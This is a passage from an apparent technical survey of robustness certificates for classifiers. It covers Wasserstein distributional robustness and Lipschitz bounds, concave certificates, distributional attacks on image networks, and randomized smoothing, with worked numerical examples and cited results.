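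On an unbounded input space, this condition is also necessary for the bound to be exact at every ε. If it fails, there are numbers C and A < L such that ℓ(z) ≤ C + A‖z − z₀‖ for all z. Under any Q within distance ε of P, the average distance from z₀ is at most ε more than it is under P. The worst expected loss is therefore at most Aε plus a constant. The Lipschitz bound grows by L per unit of ε, so it exceeds the worst expected loss once ε is large enough.

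The bound can still be exact for small ε. If some Q at distance ε raises the expected loss by r, an equal mixture of P and Q lies within ε/2 of P and raises it by r/2. The ratio R(ε)/ε therefore never increases with ε, so a bound that is exact at one radius is exact at all smaller ones.

The construction also shows why the order-1 bound needs a finite Lipschitz constant. For the squared loss, moving a share ε/t of the probability mass a distance t from zero error adds (ε/t) · t² = εt to the expected loss, which grows without limit as t increases. Higher orders penalize long moves more heavily, so they behave differently.

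### Convex losses

Every convex L-Lipschitz loss on the whole input space meets the condition. The slope of a convex function cannot decrease along a straight line, so if we start where the slope in some direction is close to L and keep moving in that direction, the slope stays at least that large. The bound is therefore exact for every P and every ε.

Wu and colleagues give the resulting formula for linear scores and credit it to Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2019):

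worst expected loss = E_P[ℓ(β·Z)] + Lip(ℓ) · ε · ‖β‖\*.

Here Z is the input multiplied by its label, and Lip(ℓ) is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the score. The last term penalizes large weights, so training against the worst distribution amounts to ordinary regularized training. Wu and colleagues prove that, for convex losses and orders above 1, the same formula holds only if the loss is linear or a shifted multiple of an absolute value.

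The formula holds even if all the data lie where the loss is flat. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − F), where F is the score multiplied by the label. If a correctly classified point has F = 11 and the score has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 5, the loss is zero at that point and stays zero until the point has moved a distance of 2. With ε = 0.1, moving a share 0.1/t of the mass a distance t raises the expected loss by 0.5 − 1/t. This increase is 0.45 at t = 20 and 0.495 at t = 200, and it approaches the Lipschitz bound of 0.5 as t grows. A large margin gives no protection in the limit, because the adversary can use the entire budget on a tiny fraction of the data.

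In regression, the adversary may also change the response y. Liu and colleagues measure the joint change in x and y by its largest coordinate, so moving y as far as the most-changed feature does not increase the measured change. The absolute error |β·x − y| then has Lipschitz constant ‖β‖₁ + 1, and because it is convex, the bound is exact. For a general regression function f, they bound the constant by Lip(ℓ) · (Lip(f) + 1), but the loss is usually not convex in x, so equality no longer follows.

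The same problem arises for neural networks. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is convex in the scores, but the scores are not linear in the input.

### When the steepest slope does not last

An earlier version of *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025), under a different title, gives a simple counterexample. The loss on the real line has slope 1 between −1 and 1 and slope 1/2 elsewhere. All the data are at x = 2. The Lipschitz constant is 1, so the bound is ε.

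The true worst-case increase in expected loss is ε/2. Moving mass to the right from 2 raises the loss by 1/2 per unit of distance. Moving it to the left lowers the loss, even though the steep part is on that side. No move raises the loss by more than half the distance moved, so no combination of moves can do better.

The answer changes if the data lie elsewhere, although the loss and its constant stay the same.

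| Location of the data | Largest rise for ε = 1 | Largest rise for ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| x = −2 | 0.83 | 3 |
| x = −1 | 1 | 3 |
| x = 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Lipschitz bound | 1 | 4 |

When the mass starts at −1, it is at the foot of the steep stretch, so the bound is exact up to ε = 2, when all the mass has crossed that stretch. When the mass starts at −2, it first has to cross a stretch of slope 1/2. The best response at ε = 1 is then to move a third of the mass a distance of 3, to x = 1. This raises the loss by 2.5 for the mass that moves and by about 0.83 on average. Moving all the mass by 1 would raise the loss by only 0.5.

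As ε increases, the ratio of the true rise to ε tends to 1/2 in all three cases, because the loss grows at that rate far to the right.

A duality theorem that Liu and colleagues restate gives the exact worst case for any continuous loss. At order 1 it is

worst expected loss = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γε + E_P[ max over z′ of (ℓ(z′) − γ‖z′ − Z‖) ] }.

The number γ is a penalty per unit of distance. For each data point Z, the inner maximum is the highest loss, over all destinations, after subtracting the penalty for moving there from Z. At γ = L, moving a point never raises its loss by more than the penalty, so the inner maximum is the original loss and the expression equals E_P[ℓ] + Lε. This is the Lipschitz bound. The true worst-case expected loss is the minimum of the expression over γ, so the bound is exact only if no smaller γ gives a smaller value.

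For the data at x = 2, no move raises the loss by more than 1/2 per unit of distance, which gives the exact rise of ε/2. More generally, let G be the largest average slope of the loss from any data point to any other input. No move raises the loss by more than G times the distance moved, so R(ε) ≤ Gε. G is 5/6 for data at −2, 1 for data at −1, and 1/2 for data at 2. This bound uses the location of the data as well as the steepness of the loss, but finding G for a network requires searching the whole input space from every data point.

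### Bounded inputs

Pixel values and many other inputs have fixed limits, so an adversary cannot move an ever smaller share of the mass ever further away. If the error in the Huber example must stay between −1 and 1, the best strategy is to move 10% of the mass to one end, which raises the expected loss by 0.05. This is half the Lipschitz bound, even though the loss reaches its maximum slope at the ends.

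Liu and colleagues give a second condition for this situation. For some point z₀, the average slope from z₀ to points at least some fixed distance away must reach or approach L. P must also have positive probability in every neighbourhood of z₀. They conclude that R(ε) = Lε, but the condition is too weak to imply this.

If the loss is z on the interval [0, 1] and P is uniform on that interval, the point z₀ = 0 satisfies the condition. However, the expected loss is 1/2 under P and cannot exceed 1, so its largest possible increase equals ε only up to ε = 1/2 and stays at 1/2 for larger ε.

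Equality can also fail for every positive ε. Let the inputs range from −1 to 1, let the loss be max(z, 0), and let P be uniform on [−1, 0]. The condition holds at z₀ = 0, since moving from there to 1 raises the loss by 1 per unit of distance. But a data point at −s must move a distance s before its loss rises. The best strategy moves the points nearest 0 all the way to 1. If a share a of the mass moves, the average distance over all the mass is a + a²/2. Setting this average equal to ε gives R(ε) = √(1 + 2ε) − 1 for ε up to 1.5. At ε = 0.1 this is about 0.095, slightly less than the bound of 0.1.

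The proof by Liu and colleagues moves mass from an ever smaller neighbourhood of z₀, which may eventually contain too little mass to use up the budget. The argument works if a share q of P lies exactly at z₀ and the average slope from z₀ to some z\* equals L. The bound is then exact up to ε = q · ‖z\* − z₀‖. In a dataset of 10,000 equally weighted points, one such point at distance 1 from z\* guarantees exactness only up to ε = 0.0001. For larger budgets, many data points need a destination to which the average slope is L.

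For smooth losses and small ε, Liu and colleagues also give a lower bound that doesn't require long moves. Let g be the largest gradient norm at the data, and suppose that a share s of the data has a gradient of this size. If the gradient changes by at most H per unit of distance, their result becomes

gε − Hε²/s ≤ R(ε) ≤ Lε.

Moving only the data points where the loss is steepest, each by ε/s, gives the lower bound. If g = L, the Lipschitz bound is therefore exact to first order in ε.

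The loss sin z, with half the data at 0 and half at π/2, shows how quickly this can stop being useful. Here g, H and L are all 1 and s is 1/2. At ε = 0.1, the formula places the rise in expected loss between 0.08 and 0.1, and the true value is about 0.099. But the data at π/2 already have the largest possible loss, and the data at 0 reach it once ε is about 0.79. So the rise never exceeds 0.5, while the Lipschitz bound keeps growing with ε.

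### ReLU networks and smooth networks

A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and its scores are linear within each region. The Lipschitz constant of the difference between two scores is therefore the largest slope of that difference in any region.

The earlier version of the paper by Le and colleagues used this structure to bound the worst expected loss by ε times the largest slope. Its condition for equality is that, in the region with the largest slope, the direction of steepest increase belongs to the recession cone, the set of directions one can follow forever without leaving the region. The mass-splitting construction then applies. The mass first travels a fixed distance from the data to the steep region, then follows this direction for as long as necessary while the loss increases at the full rate. The fixed distance becomes negligible as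 t grows.

The loss with slopes 1 and 1/2 is a small ReLU network. It is steepest on the interval from −1 to 1, and moving far enough in either direction leaves that interval, so the condition fails.

The bound may not be exact even if the region where the loss is steepest is unbounded. Suppose the loss on the plane is 3x₁ + 4 · clip(x₂), where clip(x₂) equals x₂ between 0 and 1 and is constant outside that range. In the strip 0 < x₂ < 1 the gradient is (3, 4), so the ℓ2 constant is 5. Outside the strip the gradient is (3, 0). The strip extends forever to the left and right, but a path in the loss's steepest direction, (0.6, 0.8), leaves it.

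If all the data are at the origin, the steepest path stays inside the strip for a distance of 1.25, so the Lipschitz bound is exact for ε up to 1.25. For larger ε, the largest rise is 4 + 3√(ε² − 1), which is about 18.7 at ε = 5, while the bound is 25. As ε increases, the growth in the rise per unit of ε approaches 3.

These arguments use the margin loss, which is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the true class. The loss in the earlier proof is labelled DLR (difference of logits ratio), but its formula is the margin loss. The actual DLR loss divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest scores. If the margin and this gap both grow in proportion to the distance travelled, their ratio levels off and the argument fails.

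The margin-loss result carries over to cross-entropy. With K classes, cross-entropy lies between max(0, margin loss) and that value plus log K. This difference of at most log K, divided by the distance travelled along a ray, tends to zero as the distance grows. So if the margin loss keeps rising at rate L along some ray, the average slope of cross-entropy along that ray also tends to L.

For images, the condition on the steepest direction can never hold, because every direction eventually leads out of the box of possible pixel values. The bound remains valid, and it can still be exact for small ε if the loss happens to climb at its steepest rate over a long enough distance from the data. Knowing the slopes in the regions is not enough to establish this.

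The earlier version also contained a theorem that gave a lower bound growing linearly in ε for networks with smooth activations. Such a bound cannot hold for all smooth networks. If the last hidden layer uses tanh or another bounded activation, the scores are bounded, and so are the margin loss and cross-entropy. The expected loss then cannot exceed a fixed limit, however the inputs are redistributed.

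For instance, with the loss tanh x and all the data at 0, the largest rise in expected loss is tanh ε. At ε = 0.1 this is 0.0997, close to the Lipschitz bound of 0.1, but at ε = 5 it is only 0.9999, while the bound is 5. The proof of the smooth lower bound relies on the ReLU case, which depends on linear regions that smooth networks don't generally have. Smooth networks whose scores keep growing can still meet the bound, but only if their average slope tends to L far from the data.

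### From expected loss to accuracy

The current version of the paper no longer contains the slope counterexample or the theorems about ReLU and smooth networks. Le and colleagues now ask whether the worst expected loss would be a good guide to the worst classification error if one could compute both exactly.

They prove that a loss must have a particular form to rank classifiers in the same order as their worst-case error for every finite dataset, every positive ε and every pair of score functions. It must be a positive constant times the error indicator, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, plus a number that depends only on the true label. The result holds for every order of the Wasserstein distance, and also if the inputs have to stay within a bounded ball.

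A loss of this form, like the predicted class, has no finite Lipschitz constant unless the prediction never changes, so any Lipschitz bound on expected loss must use a substitute loss.

Le and colleagues show that worst expected loss can be a badly misleading substitute for worst-case error when the loss is cross-entropy, the margin loss, the hinge loss or one of several others. For any ε, they construct a dataset and two classifiers where the one with the lower worst expected loss has a worst-case error close to 100%, and the other has a worst-case error of zero.

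Their construction uses scores that jump at a single point, but the reversal doesn't depend on the jump. For example, suppose all the data are at x = 0, ε = 0.99, and we compare two classifiers by their margin loss. Classifier A has loss −100|x − 1|, and classifier B has loss −0.5 everywhere. We count a tie as an error, as Le and colleagues do.

The adversary can move 99% of the data to x = 1, where A's scores tie. This gives A an error of 99% and an expected loss of −1, which equals its Lipschitz bound of −100 + 100 · 0.99. Classifier B never makes an error, but its worst expected loss is −0.5, which is higher. Both bounds are exact, but they rank the classifiers in the wrong order because the 1% of the data left at x = 0 has a large enough margin to outweigh the errors on the other 99%.

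Le and colleagues also report a pair of trained CIFAR-10 networks that accuracy and cross-entropy rank in opposite orders under their attack.

We can avoid the problem by choosing a loss that limits the credit for large margins. Let F be positive for correct predictions and have Lipschitz constant L, and take the loss that equals 1 for F ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at F = c, and stays at 0 beyond. This loss is never smaller than the error indicator, and its Lipschitz constant is at most L/c. The worst-case error is therefore at most

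E_P[loss] + Lε/c

for every positive c, so we can choose the c that gives the smallest value.

If F is the signed distance to the decision boundary, this procedure gives the exact worst-case error. Le and colleagues describe a result of Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2023) that reduces the worst-case error on a finite dataset to allocating a fixed budget. Turning a data point into an error uses budget in proportion to its distance from the nearest error, so the adversary moves the closest points first. Applying the duality formula to the error indicator gives the same answer. Its inner maximum is max(0, 1 − γd) for a point at distance d from the nearest error. This is the loss above with c = 1/γ, so minimizing over c is the same as minimizing over γ.

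Suppose half the data are at distance 1 from the boundary and half at distance 3, and let ε = 1. The adversary uses 0.5 of this to move the nearer half across. The remaining 0.5 is enough to move a further sixth of the data, so the worst-case error is 2/3. With c = 3, the average loss on the original data and the Lipschitz term are both 1/3, so the bound is also 2/3. With c = 1, the average loss is zero but the Lipschitz term is 1, so the bound is 1, which is useless.

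The ramp score from the first section gives the same decisions as the signed distance t, but its bound is much too high. With all the data at t = 2, the adversary can cause errors on at most a fraction ε/2 of the data. The ramp has a margin of 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 10, so for ε below 0.1 the best choice is c = 1 and the bound is 10ε. This is twenty times the worst-case error, and the ramp's certified radius was smaller than the true distance by the same factor.

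## What changes when every input, and not only the average, has a limited perturbation?

The order-1 bound is often exact only because the adversary can move a tiny share of the data very far. Most research on adversarial examples excludes such moves by letting each input move at most a distance ε. The Lipschitz bound still holds against this weaker adversary, but it is exact far less often.

### Wasserstein balls shrink as the order rises

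An adversary that can move every input by at most ε corresponds exactly to a Wasserstein ball of infinite order. The ball of radius ε around a distribution P contains Q only if some plan turns P into Q without moving any mass further than ε. The adversary can therefore move each input separately to the point of highest loss within distance ε, and the worst expected loss is the average of these highest losses. Standard adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs, tries to minimize the same average, as Bai, He and colleagues (2023) point out in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*.

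At a finite order p, the adversary must keep the p-th-power average of the distances within ε. For any given plan, this average cannot fall as p rises, because higher powers give more weight to long moves. A distribution within ε of P at one order is therefore within ε at every lower order. The order-1 ball is the largest and the infinite-order ball the smallest, so the worst expected loss cannot rise as the order rises.

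Since the order-1 ball contains all the others, the bound Lε on the rise in expected loss holds at every order. But it is exact at infinite order only if every data point has another point at distance ε where the loss is Lε higher. By the Lipschitz inequality, the loss must then rise at rate L along the whole segment between them. A steep stretch more than ε away from the data doesn't affect whether the bound is exact, however long it is.

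### The logistic loss at one point

Suppose all the data are at x = 0 and the loss is log(1 + e^x), the logistic loss for a linear score. Its slope is 1/2 at the data and approaches 1 as x grows, so L = 1. The loss is convex, so the order-1 bound is exact. For ε = 0.1, the worst-case rise at order 1 is 0.1, which the adversary can approach but not reach.

A pointwise adversary can only move the data to x = 0.1. This raises the loss by about 0.051, from log 2 to log(1 + e^0.1), so the Lipschitz bound is almost twice the actual increase.

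| ε | Order-1 worst case and Lipschitz bound | Pointwise worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.620 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.314 |

The difference never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, so the bound is proportionally loosest for small budgets. It is also looser for data with a large margin. For data at x = −5, where the model is confidently correct, the pointwise rise for ε = 0.1 is only 0.0007, while the order-1 worst case is still 0.1, about 142 times as large.

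When the data is at 0, the order-2 worst case equals the pointwise one. At order 2, moving a share s of the mass a distance t uses st² of the budget ε² = 0.01. The adversary can therefore move only 1% of the mass a distance of 1, which raises the expected loss by 0.006. Moving all the mass by 0.1 raises the expected loss by 0.051, and no other combination of moves raises it more.

### Replacing the slope with a growth function

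The Lipschitz bound reduces the whole loss to one slope. Chu instead uses the growth function of the loss at each data point z:

Δ_z(t) = the largest increase in loss reachable from z within distance t.

At infinite order, the average of Δ_z(ε) over the data is the exact worst-case rise. At a finite order p, the average of t^p may be at most ε^p, where t is the distance each unit of mass moves. It helps to write the growth as a function of u = t^p, as f_z(u) = Δ_z(u^(1/p)).

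Take a single data point first. One option for the adversary is to move a share ε^p/u of the mass at cost u and leave the rest in place. The best such move raises the expected loss by

S(ε^p) = max over u ≥ ε^p of ε^p · f(u)/u.

S is the least star-shaped majorant of f, the smallest function that is never below f and whose ratio to u never increases. The adversary can achieve or at least approach a rise of S(ε^p), so the worst case is at least S(ε^p).

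The upper bound uses the least concave majorant C, the smallest concave function that is never below f. Moving a unit of mass at transport cost u raises its loss by at most f(u), and so by at most C(u). Because C is concave, the average of C(u) over a transport plan is at most C of the average cost, by Jensen's inequality. The average loss therefore rises by at most C(ε^p), which is Chu's concave certificate.

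For a single data point, the concave certificate is always exact. Each value of C is the height of a line between two points on the graph of f, or a limit of such heights, and the adversary can split the mass between the two corresponding distances. In the lower bound, the adversary can only move some of the mass by one distance and leave the rest in place, so the lower bound equals the upper bound when one distance is enough.

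A loss with two steps shows the difference. Suppose that, as we move away from the data point, the loss rises at slope 1 up to distance 1, stays flat up to distance 2, rises at slope 1 again up to distance 3 and is flat afterwards. For order 1 and ε = 2:

| Strategy or bound | Rise in expected loss |
|---|---|
| Move all the mass by up to 2 (pointwise worst case) | 1 |
| Move two thirds of the mass by 3 (lower bound) | 1.33 |
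| Move half by 1 and half by 3 (upper bound and true value) | 1.5 |
| Lipschitz bound | 2 |

In the logistic example, the lower and upper bounds meet at order 1 because the growth per unit of distance keeps increasing towards 1. They also meet at every order above about 1.28. At those orders f is already concave, so both majorants equal f and the worst case is the pointwise one.

With several data points, Chu's lower bound averages S over the data, which amounts to giving every point the same budget. The upper bound takes the largest growth function at each distance before forming the concave majorant, which amounts to treating every point as if it were the most vulnerable one. Either bound can be the inexact one. Take the earlier loss with slope 1 between −1 and 1 and slope 1/2 elsewhere, with half the data at −1 and half at 2, at order 1:

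| ε | Lower bound | True rise | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

At ε = 1, the adversary uses the whole budget to move the half at −1 across the steep stretch. At ε = 2, the adversary has budget left after that move, but it raises the loss by only 1/2 per unit of distance. In general, we find the exact value by dividing the budget among the data points to maximize the average of their individual concave majorants. If the loss is linear, the two bounds agree for every dataset because all data points have the same growth function.

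### Losses without a Lipschitz constant

The concave certificate can be finite when the Lipschitz constant is infinite. Chu's main example is the loss |y − ⟨x, θ⟩|^α for a linear model with weights θ, where the adversary can change x but not y. If the error at a data point is c, moving x by t can raise the loss by

(|c| + t‖θ‖\*)^α − |c|^α.

For large t this grows like t^α, while the move counts as t^p in the constraint. If α is greater than p, moving a tiny share of the mass far enough raises the expected loss without limit, for any positive ε. If α is at most p, the worst case is finite. The squared loss therefore has an infinite worst case at order 1 and a finite one from order 2 upwards. Chu proves that, for any loss at a finite order, both bounds are either finite at every ε or infinite at every ε.

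Suppose half the data have an error of 1 and half an error of 3, with ‖θ‖\* = 1 and ε = 0.1. At order 2, the adversary does best by moving the inputs by 0.045 and 0.134, in proportion to their errors. This raises the average squared loss by 0.457. Chu's lower bound is 0.41, which is also the pointwise worst case, and the upper bound is 0.61. The upper bound is loose because it uses the larger error, 3, for every input.

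The square root of the absolute error has an infinite slope at zero, so its Lipschitz bound is infinite. If all the data have zero error, its growth function is √(t‖θ‖\*), which is concave, so the worst-case rise is √(ε‖θ‖\*) at every order.

Computing growth functions exactly is usually intractable for a deep network. Chu therefore bounds the change in each layer's output by a concave function of the distance its input moves, and composes these functions. For a saturating activation such as tanh, the function levels off, so the composed bound is smaller than the product of Lipschitz constants. For ReLU, linear layers and cross-entropy, the function is a straight line whose slope is the Lipschitz constant, so the bound for a plain ReLU network is the same as the product of Lipschitz constants.

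The gain also shrinks as layers get wider, because an adversary can spread its perturbation over all the units so that none comes close to saturating. For a tanh layer with n units and ℓ2 distances, Chu's function is 2√n · tanh(t/(2√n)). At t = 1 it equals 0.924 for one unit, 0.995 for 16 and 0.9999 for 1,000, against a Lipschitz bound of 1. Chu still clearly improved on the Lipschitz bound for a small network with two layers of 16 tanh units, trained to predict travel times in Madrid.

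### Gradient approximations

A cheaper alternative uses only the gradients at the data. Bai and colleagues build on a theorem by Bartl, Drapeau, Obłój and Wiesel (2021), which gives the worst-case rise for orders above 1 as

ε · (E_P[‖∇ℓ‖\*^q])^(1/q) + an error that shrinks faster than ε,

where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For pointwise perturbations, q is 1 and the formula uses the mean gradient norm. At order 2 it uses the root mean square, which gives more weight to inputs where the loss is steep.

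This approximation is not an upper bound. In the squared-loss example it gives 0.447 at order 2, while the true rise is 0.457. For the logistic loss with the data at 0, it gives 0.05 instead of 0.051. It is too low in both cases because the loss gets steeper as the inputs move. Where the loss flattens out, the approximation is too high.

At order 1, the formula can fail however small ε is. It would use the largest gradient norm at any data point, which is 1/2 in the logistic example, and so give a worst-case rise of ε/2. The true worst-case rise is ε because, with any positive budget, the adversary can reach the distant region where the loss is steeper.

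Bai and colleagues also turn the approximation into an estimated lower bound on accuracy under attack. They subtract the average loss on correctly classified images from the average loss on misclassified ones, and treat the difference as the loss added by each new error. Dividing the predicted rise in loss by this difference gives the predicted fall in accuracy. In practice, an image near the decision boundary can become misclassified with hardly any increase in loss. Their theorem avoids this problem by assuming that small attacks rarely succeed.

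Bai and colleagues computed their upper and lower estimates for 100 images on a large network, WideResNet-70-16, in about 1.5 seconds, compared with about 40 minutes for AutoAttack, a standard set of pointwise attacks. The estimates worked well for small budgets, but at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the estimated lower bound for some networks was higher than their accuracy under attack, so it was not a valid lower bound.

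### What distributional attacks find

An attack within a larger ball should be able to do at least as much damage, but only if it distributes its perturbations well across images. Bai and colleagues tested this on leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of image classifiers trained to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, AutoAttack reduced average accuracy to 57.7%. Their order-2 attack, despite its larger ball, reduced it only to 61.3% when it followed the gradient of cross-entropy. It reduced accuracy to 45.5% only with a loss that is zero for images the network already misclassifies, which kept the attack from using any of its budget to make wrong predictions worse.

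Splitting each image's weight is not enough either. In *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the earlier version of their paper, Le, Dao and colleagues tried moving half of the weight by up to √2 · ε and leaving the other half in place. This is allowed at order 2, but it left a WideResNet-94-16 with 77.1% accuracy, higher than the 73.5% after the best pointwise attack. Half the weight stayed on the original images, which the network classified with 93.7% accuracy.

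The better strategy is to use the budget on the images nearest to an error. In the earlier example, with half the data at distance 1 from the boundary, half at distance 3 and ε = 1, this gave a worst-case error of two thirds at order 1. At order 2 the worst-case error is only 55.6%, because moving a unit of the more distant data to an error uses 3² = 9 units of the budget instead of 3. For pointwise perturbations it is 50%.

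Le and colleagues apply this idea to 18 networks in the latest version of their paper. They search for candidate adversarial images and then choose how much weight to move to each, maximizing classification error directly. For four of the networks, the table gives the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks reached at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network and dataset | No attack | Pointwise | Order 2 | Order 1 |
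|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 73.8% | 42.6% | 28.5% |
| WideResNet-82-8, CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 71.7% | 39.5% | 25.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 56.0% | 25.2% | 12.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 65.5% | 27.9% | 4.1% | 0.0% |

Every column uses the same value of ε, but only the pointwise column applies it to each image separately. There, no pixel can change by more than 8/255. In the other columns, an adversary could change a single image by up to about four times as much, or an eighth of the full pixel range, as long as it changed other images less.

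In the earlier version, Le and colleagues concluded that standard benchmarks significantly overestimate robustness. That is true only if the relevant adversary is distributional. The benchmarks measure pointwise robustness, and lower accuracy in a larger ball doesn't show that those measurements are wrong.

Comparing attacks at the same order is fairer. At order 2, the attack by Bai and colleagues left the WideResNet-94-16 with 58.7% accuracy in these tests, and the new attack left it with 42.6%. Both attacks had the same perturbation budget, so the difference comes from how they used it.

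No valid order-1 certificate can guarantee more than 28.5% accuracy for the WideResNet-94-16 at this budget, because the order-1 attack produced a distribution on which the model has that accuracy. Its pointwise accuracy could be as high as 73.5%, the accuracy remaining after the best pointwise attack. If the real adversary is pointwise, even a perfect order-1 certificate could therefore understate robustness by about 45 percentage points.

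### Why the worst loss can rank classifiers wrongly

Even with the right order and an exact value for the worst expected loss, the resulting ranking can differ from the ranking by worst-case error. The earlier example used order 1 and a single data point, and similar examples exist at every finite order. Le and colleagues give an example for pointwise perturbations that uses two data points.

Suppose 90% of the data are at x = 0 and 10% are at x = 3ε, all with the same label. Let classifier A have a large margin everywhere except near x = ε, where its scores tie. As before, a tie counts as an error. Let classifier B have the same tiny positive margin everywhere. A pointwise adversary can move the data at 0 to the tie, but the data at 3ε are too far away.

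With the logistic loss and margins of 5 for A and 0.01 for B, the exact worst cases are:

| Classifier | Worst expected loss | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.625 | 90% |
| B | 0.688 | 0% |

The loss ranks A first because B's correct predictions are barely better than ties, while A has almost no loss on the 10% of the data that the adversary can't move to an error. Le and colleagues let A's score jump at x = ε, but a margin of min(5, 5|x − ε|/ε) gives the same numbers and has a finite Lipschitz constant.

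The construction works for any loss that is at least as high for some correct predictions as for the mildest errors. With more than two classes, cross-entropy can even be lower for a wrong prediction than for a correct one at the same input. If a network gives the true class a probability of 0.45 and another class 0.5, it is wrong and its loss is 0.80. A network that gives the true class 0.3 and every other class less is right, but its loss is 1.20. Le and colleagues found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the wrong network has the lower loss on a single unperturbed image.

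For pointwise perturbations, certified robust accuracy counts inputs instead of averaging losses, so a very large margin at one input cannot make up for an error at another.

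## Against which classifiers is the randomized smoothing certificate tight?

The certificates so far need an upper bound on a trained network's Lipschitz constant, which is hard to compute for large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this by replacing the network with a classifier that changes slowly by construction. This classifier adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class that the original network, called the base classifier, predicts most often.

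*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analyses Gaussian noise, which adds an independent normal variable with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. With two classes, let p(x) be the probability that the base classifier returns class A on a noisy copy of x. The smoothed classifier predicts A wherever p(x) is above 1/2. The certificate uses only σ and p(x) and assumes nothing else about the base classifier.

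### How fast the smoothed score can change

p is smooth even if the base classifier jumps from one class to the other. To find the steepest slope p can have in a given direction, let Z be the component of the noise in that direction, in units of σ. The slope of p is then 1/σ times the average of Z · f, where f is 1 when the base classifier returns A and 0 otherwise.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, ask how large this average can be when f must equal 1 with probability p. If f is 1 at some low value of Z and 0 at a higher one, swapping the two raises the average and leaves p unchanged. The maximum therefore has f = 1 for all values of Z above some threshold, so class A occupies a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. This gives

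slope of p ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / σ,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ is its density.

The limit is 0.40/σ at p = 0.5 but only 0.18/σ at p = 0.9. If we rescale the score to Φ⁻¹(p), we divide its slope by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the limit becomes 1/σ everywhere. This is the same trick as applying the inverse of tanh to a tanh score. The rescaled score is zero where the two classes tie, so the two-class certificate is

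R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is about 0.64. Without the rescaling, we would divide the margin, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, by the largest slope p can have anywhere, which is 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.80. The certified radius would then be only about 0.50.

| Probability of the top class | Radius from the largest slope of p | Radius from the rescaled score |
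|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.127 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.63 | 1.55 |

The two radii nearly agree when the vote is close. As p nears 1, the first approaches about 0.63 while the second grows without limit. Salman and colleagues also state a Lipschitz constant for p, but it is twice as large as necessary and would give a radius of only 0.25 in the worked example.

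### The half-space

Suppose the base classifier returns A on one side of a flat boundary and B on the other, and x is on A's side, at distance b from the boundary. Noise moves x across the boundary only if its component toward the boundary exceeds b, so p(x) = Φ(b/σ). The rescaled score Φ⁻¹(p) is b/σ, a linear function of the input, and the certified radius is σ · b/σ = b, which is the true distance to the boundary for any σ. Cohen and colleagues also show that smoothing a two-class linear classifier does not change any of its predictions.

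They instead derive the certificate from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in hypothesis testing. Suppose the base classifier returns A with probability 0.9 on noisy copies of x. For a fixed perturbation δ, the lemma gives the lowest probability with which the classifier could return A on noisy copies of x + δ.

Every point z has one probability density under the noise around x and another under the noise around x + δ. The worst base classifier has to collect a total of 0.9 under the first while collecting as little as possible under the second. It should therefore assign A to the points where the ratio of the second density to the first is lowest. For Gaussian noise this ratio is

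exp( (δ · (z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ² ),

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The points with the lowest ratios form a half-space on the side facing away from δ. Around x + δ, this half-space has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − ‖δ‖/σ), which falls to 1/2 when ‖δ‖ reaches 0.64.

For any perturbation longer than R, some half-space classifier matches the observed probability but changes its smoothed prediction under that perturbation, so no certificate that uses only this probability can cover it. The bound is therefore tight for the class. The cone played the same role for ordinary Lipschitz certificates, but a single cone reaches zero in every direction. Here each direction needs its own half-space, and the certificate has to allow for all of them.

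With more than two classes, let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up. The certificate becomes

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The extremal base classifier returns A on one side of a slab, B on the other side, and the remaining classes inside it. Moving the input towards B lowers the rescaled score of A and raises that of B, both at the maximum rate of 1/σ.

### Tight for the class but rarely exact

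For two classes, the radius is exact only if the base classifier is a half-space, except on a set of points that the noise hits with probability zero. At the nearest point where the smoothed prediction changes, p is 1/2. If that point is at distance R, p has fallen to the Neyman–Pearson lower bound, which only a half-space reaches.

With other base classifiers, the smoothed classifier can be far more robust than its certificate shows. Cohen and colleagues give an example on a line, where the base classifier returns B on a short interval around 0 and A everywhere else. With σ = 0.5 and an interval from −0.063 to 0.063, adding noise to the input 0 gives a point in the interval 10% of the time, so p(0) = 0.9 and the certified radius is 0.64. But every other input has a higher probability of A, so the smoothed classifier predicts A everywhere and the true radius is infinite. Widening the interval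 until p(0) is just above 1/2 makes the certified radius at 0 as small as we like without changing any of the smoothed classifier's predictions.

Estimating the probabilities introduces more slack. Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues count votes over 100,000 noisy copies and use a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If 90,000 copies vote for A and σ = 0.5, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius drops from 0.64 to 0.63. The loss is much larger for very robust inputs, because even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example.

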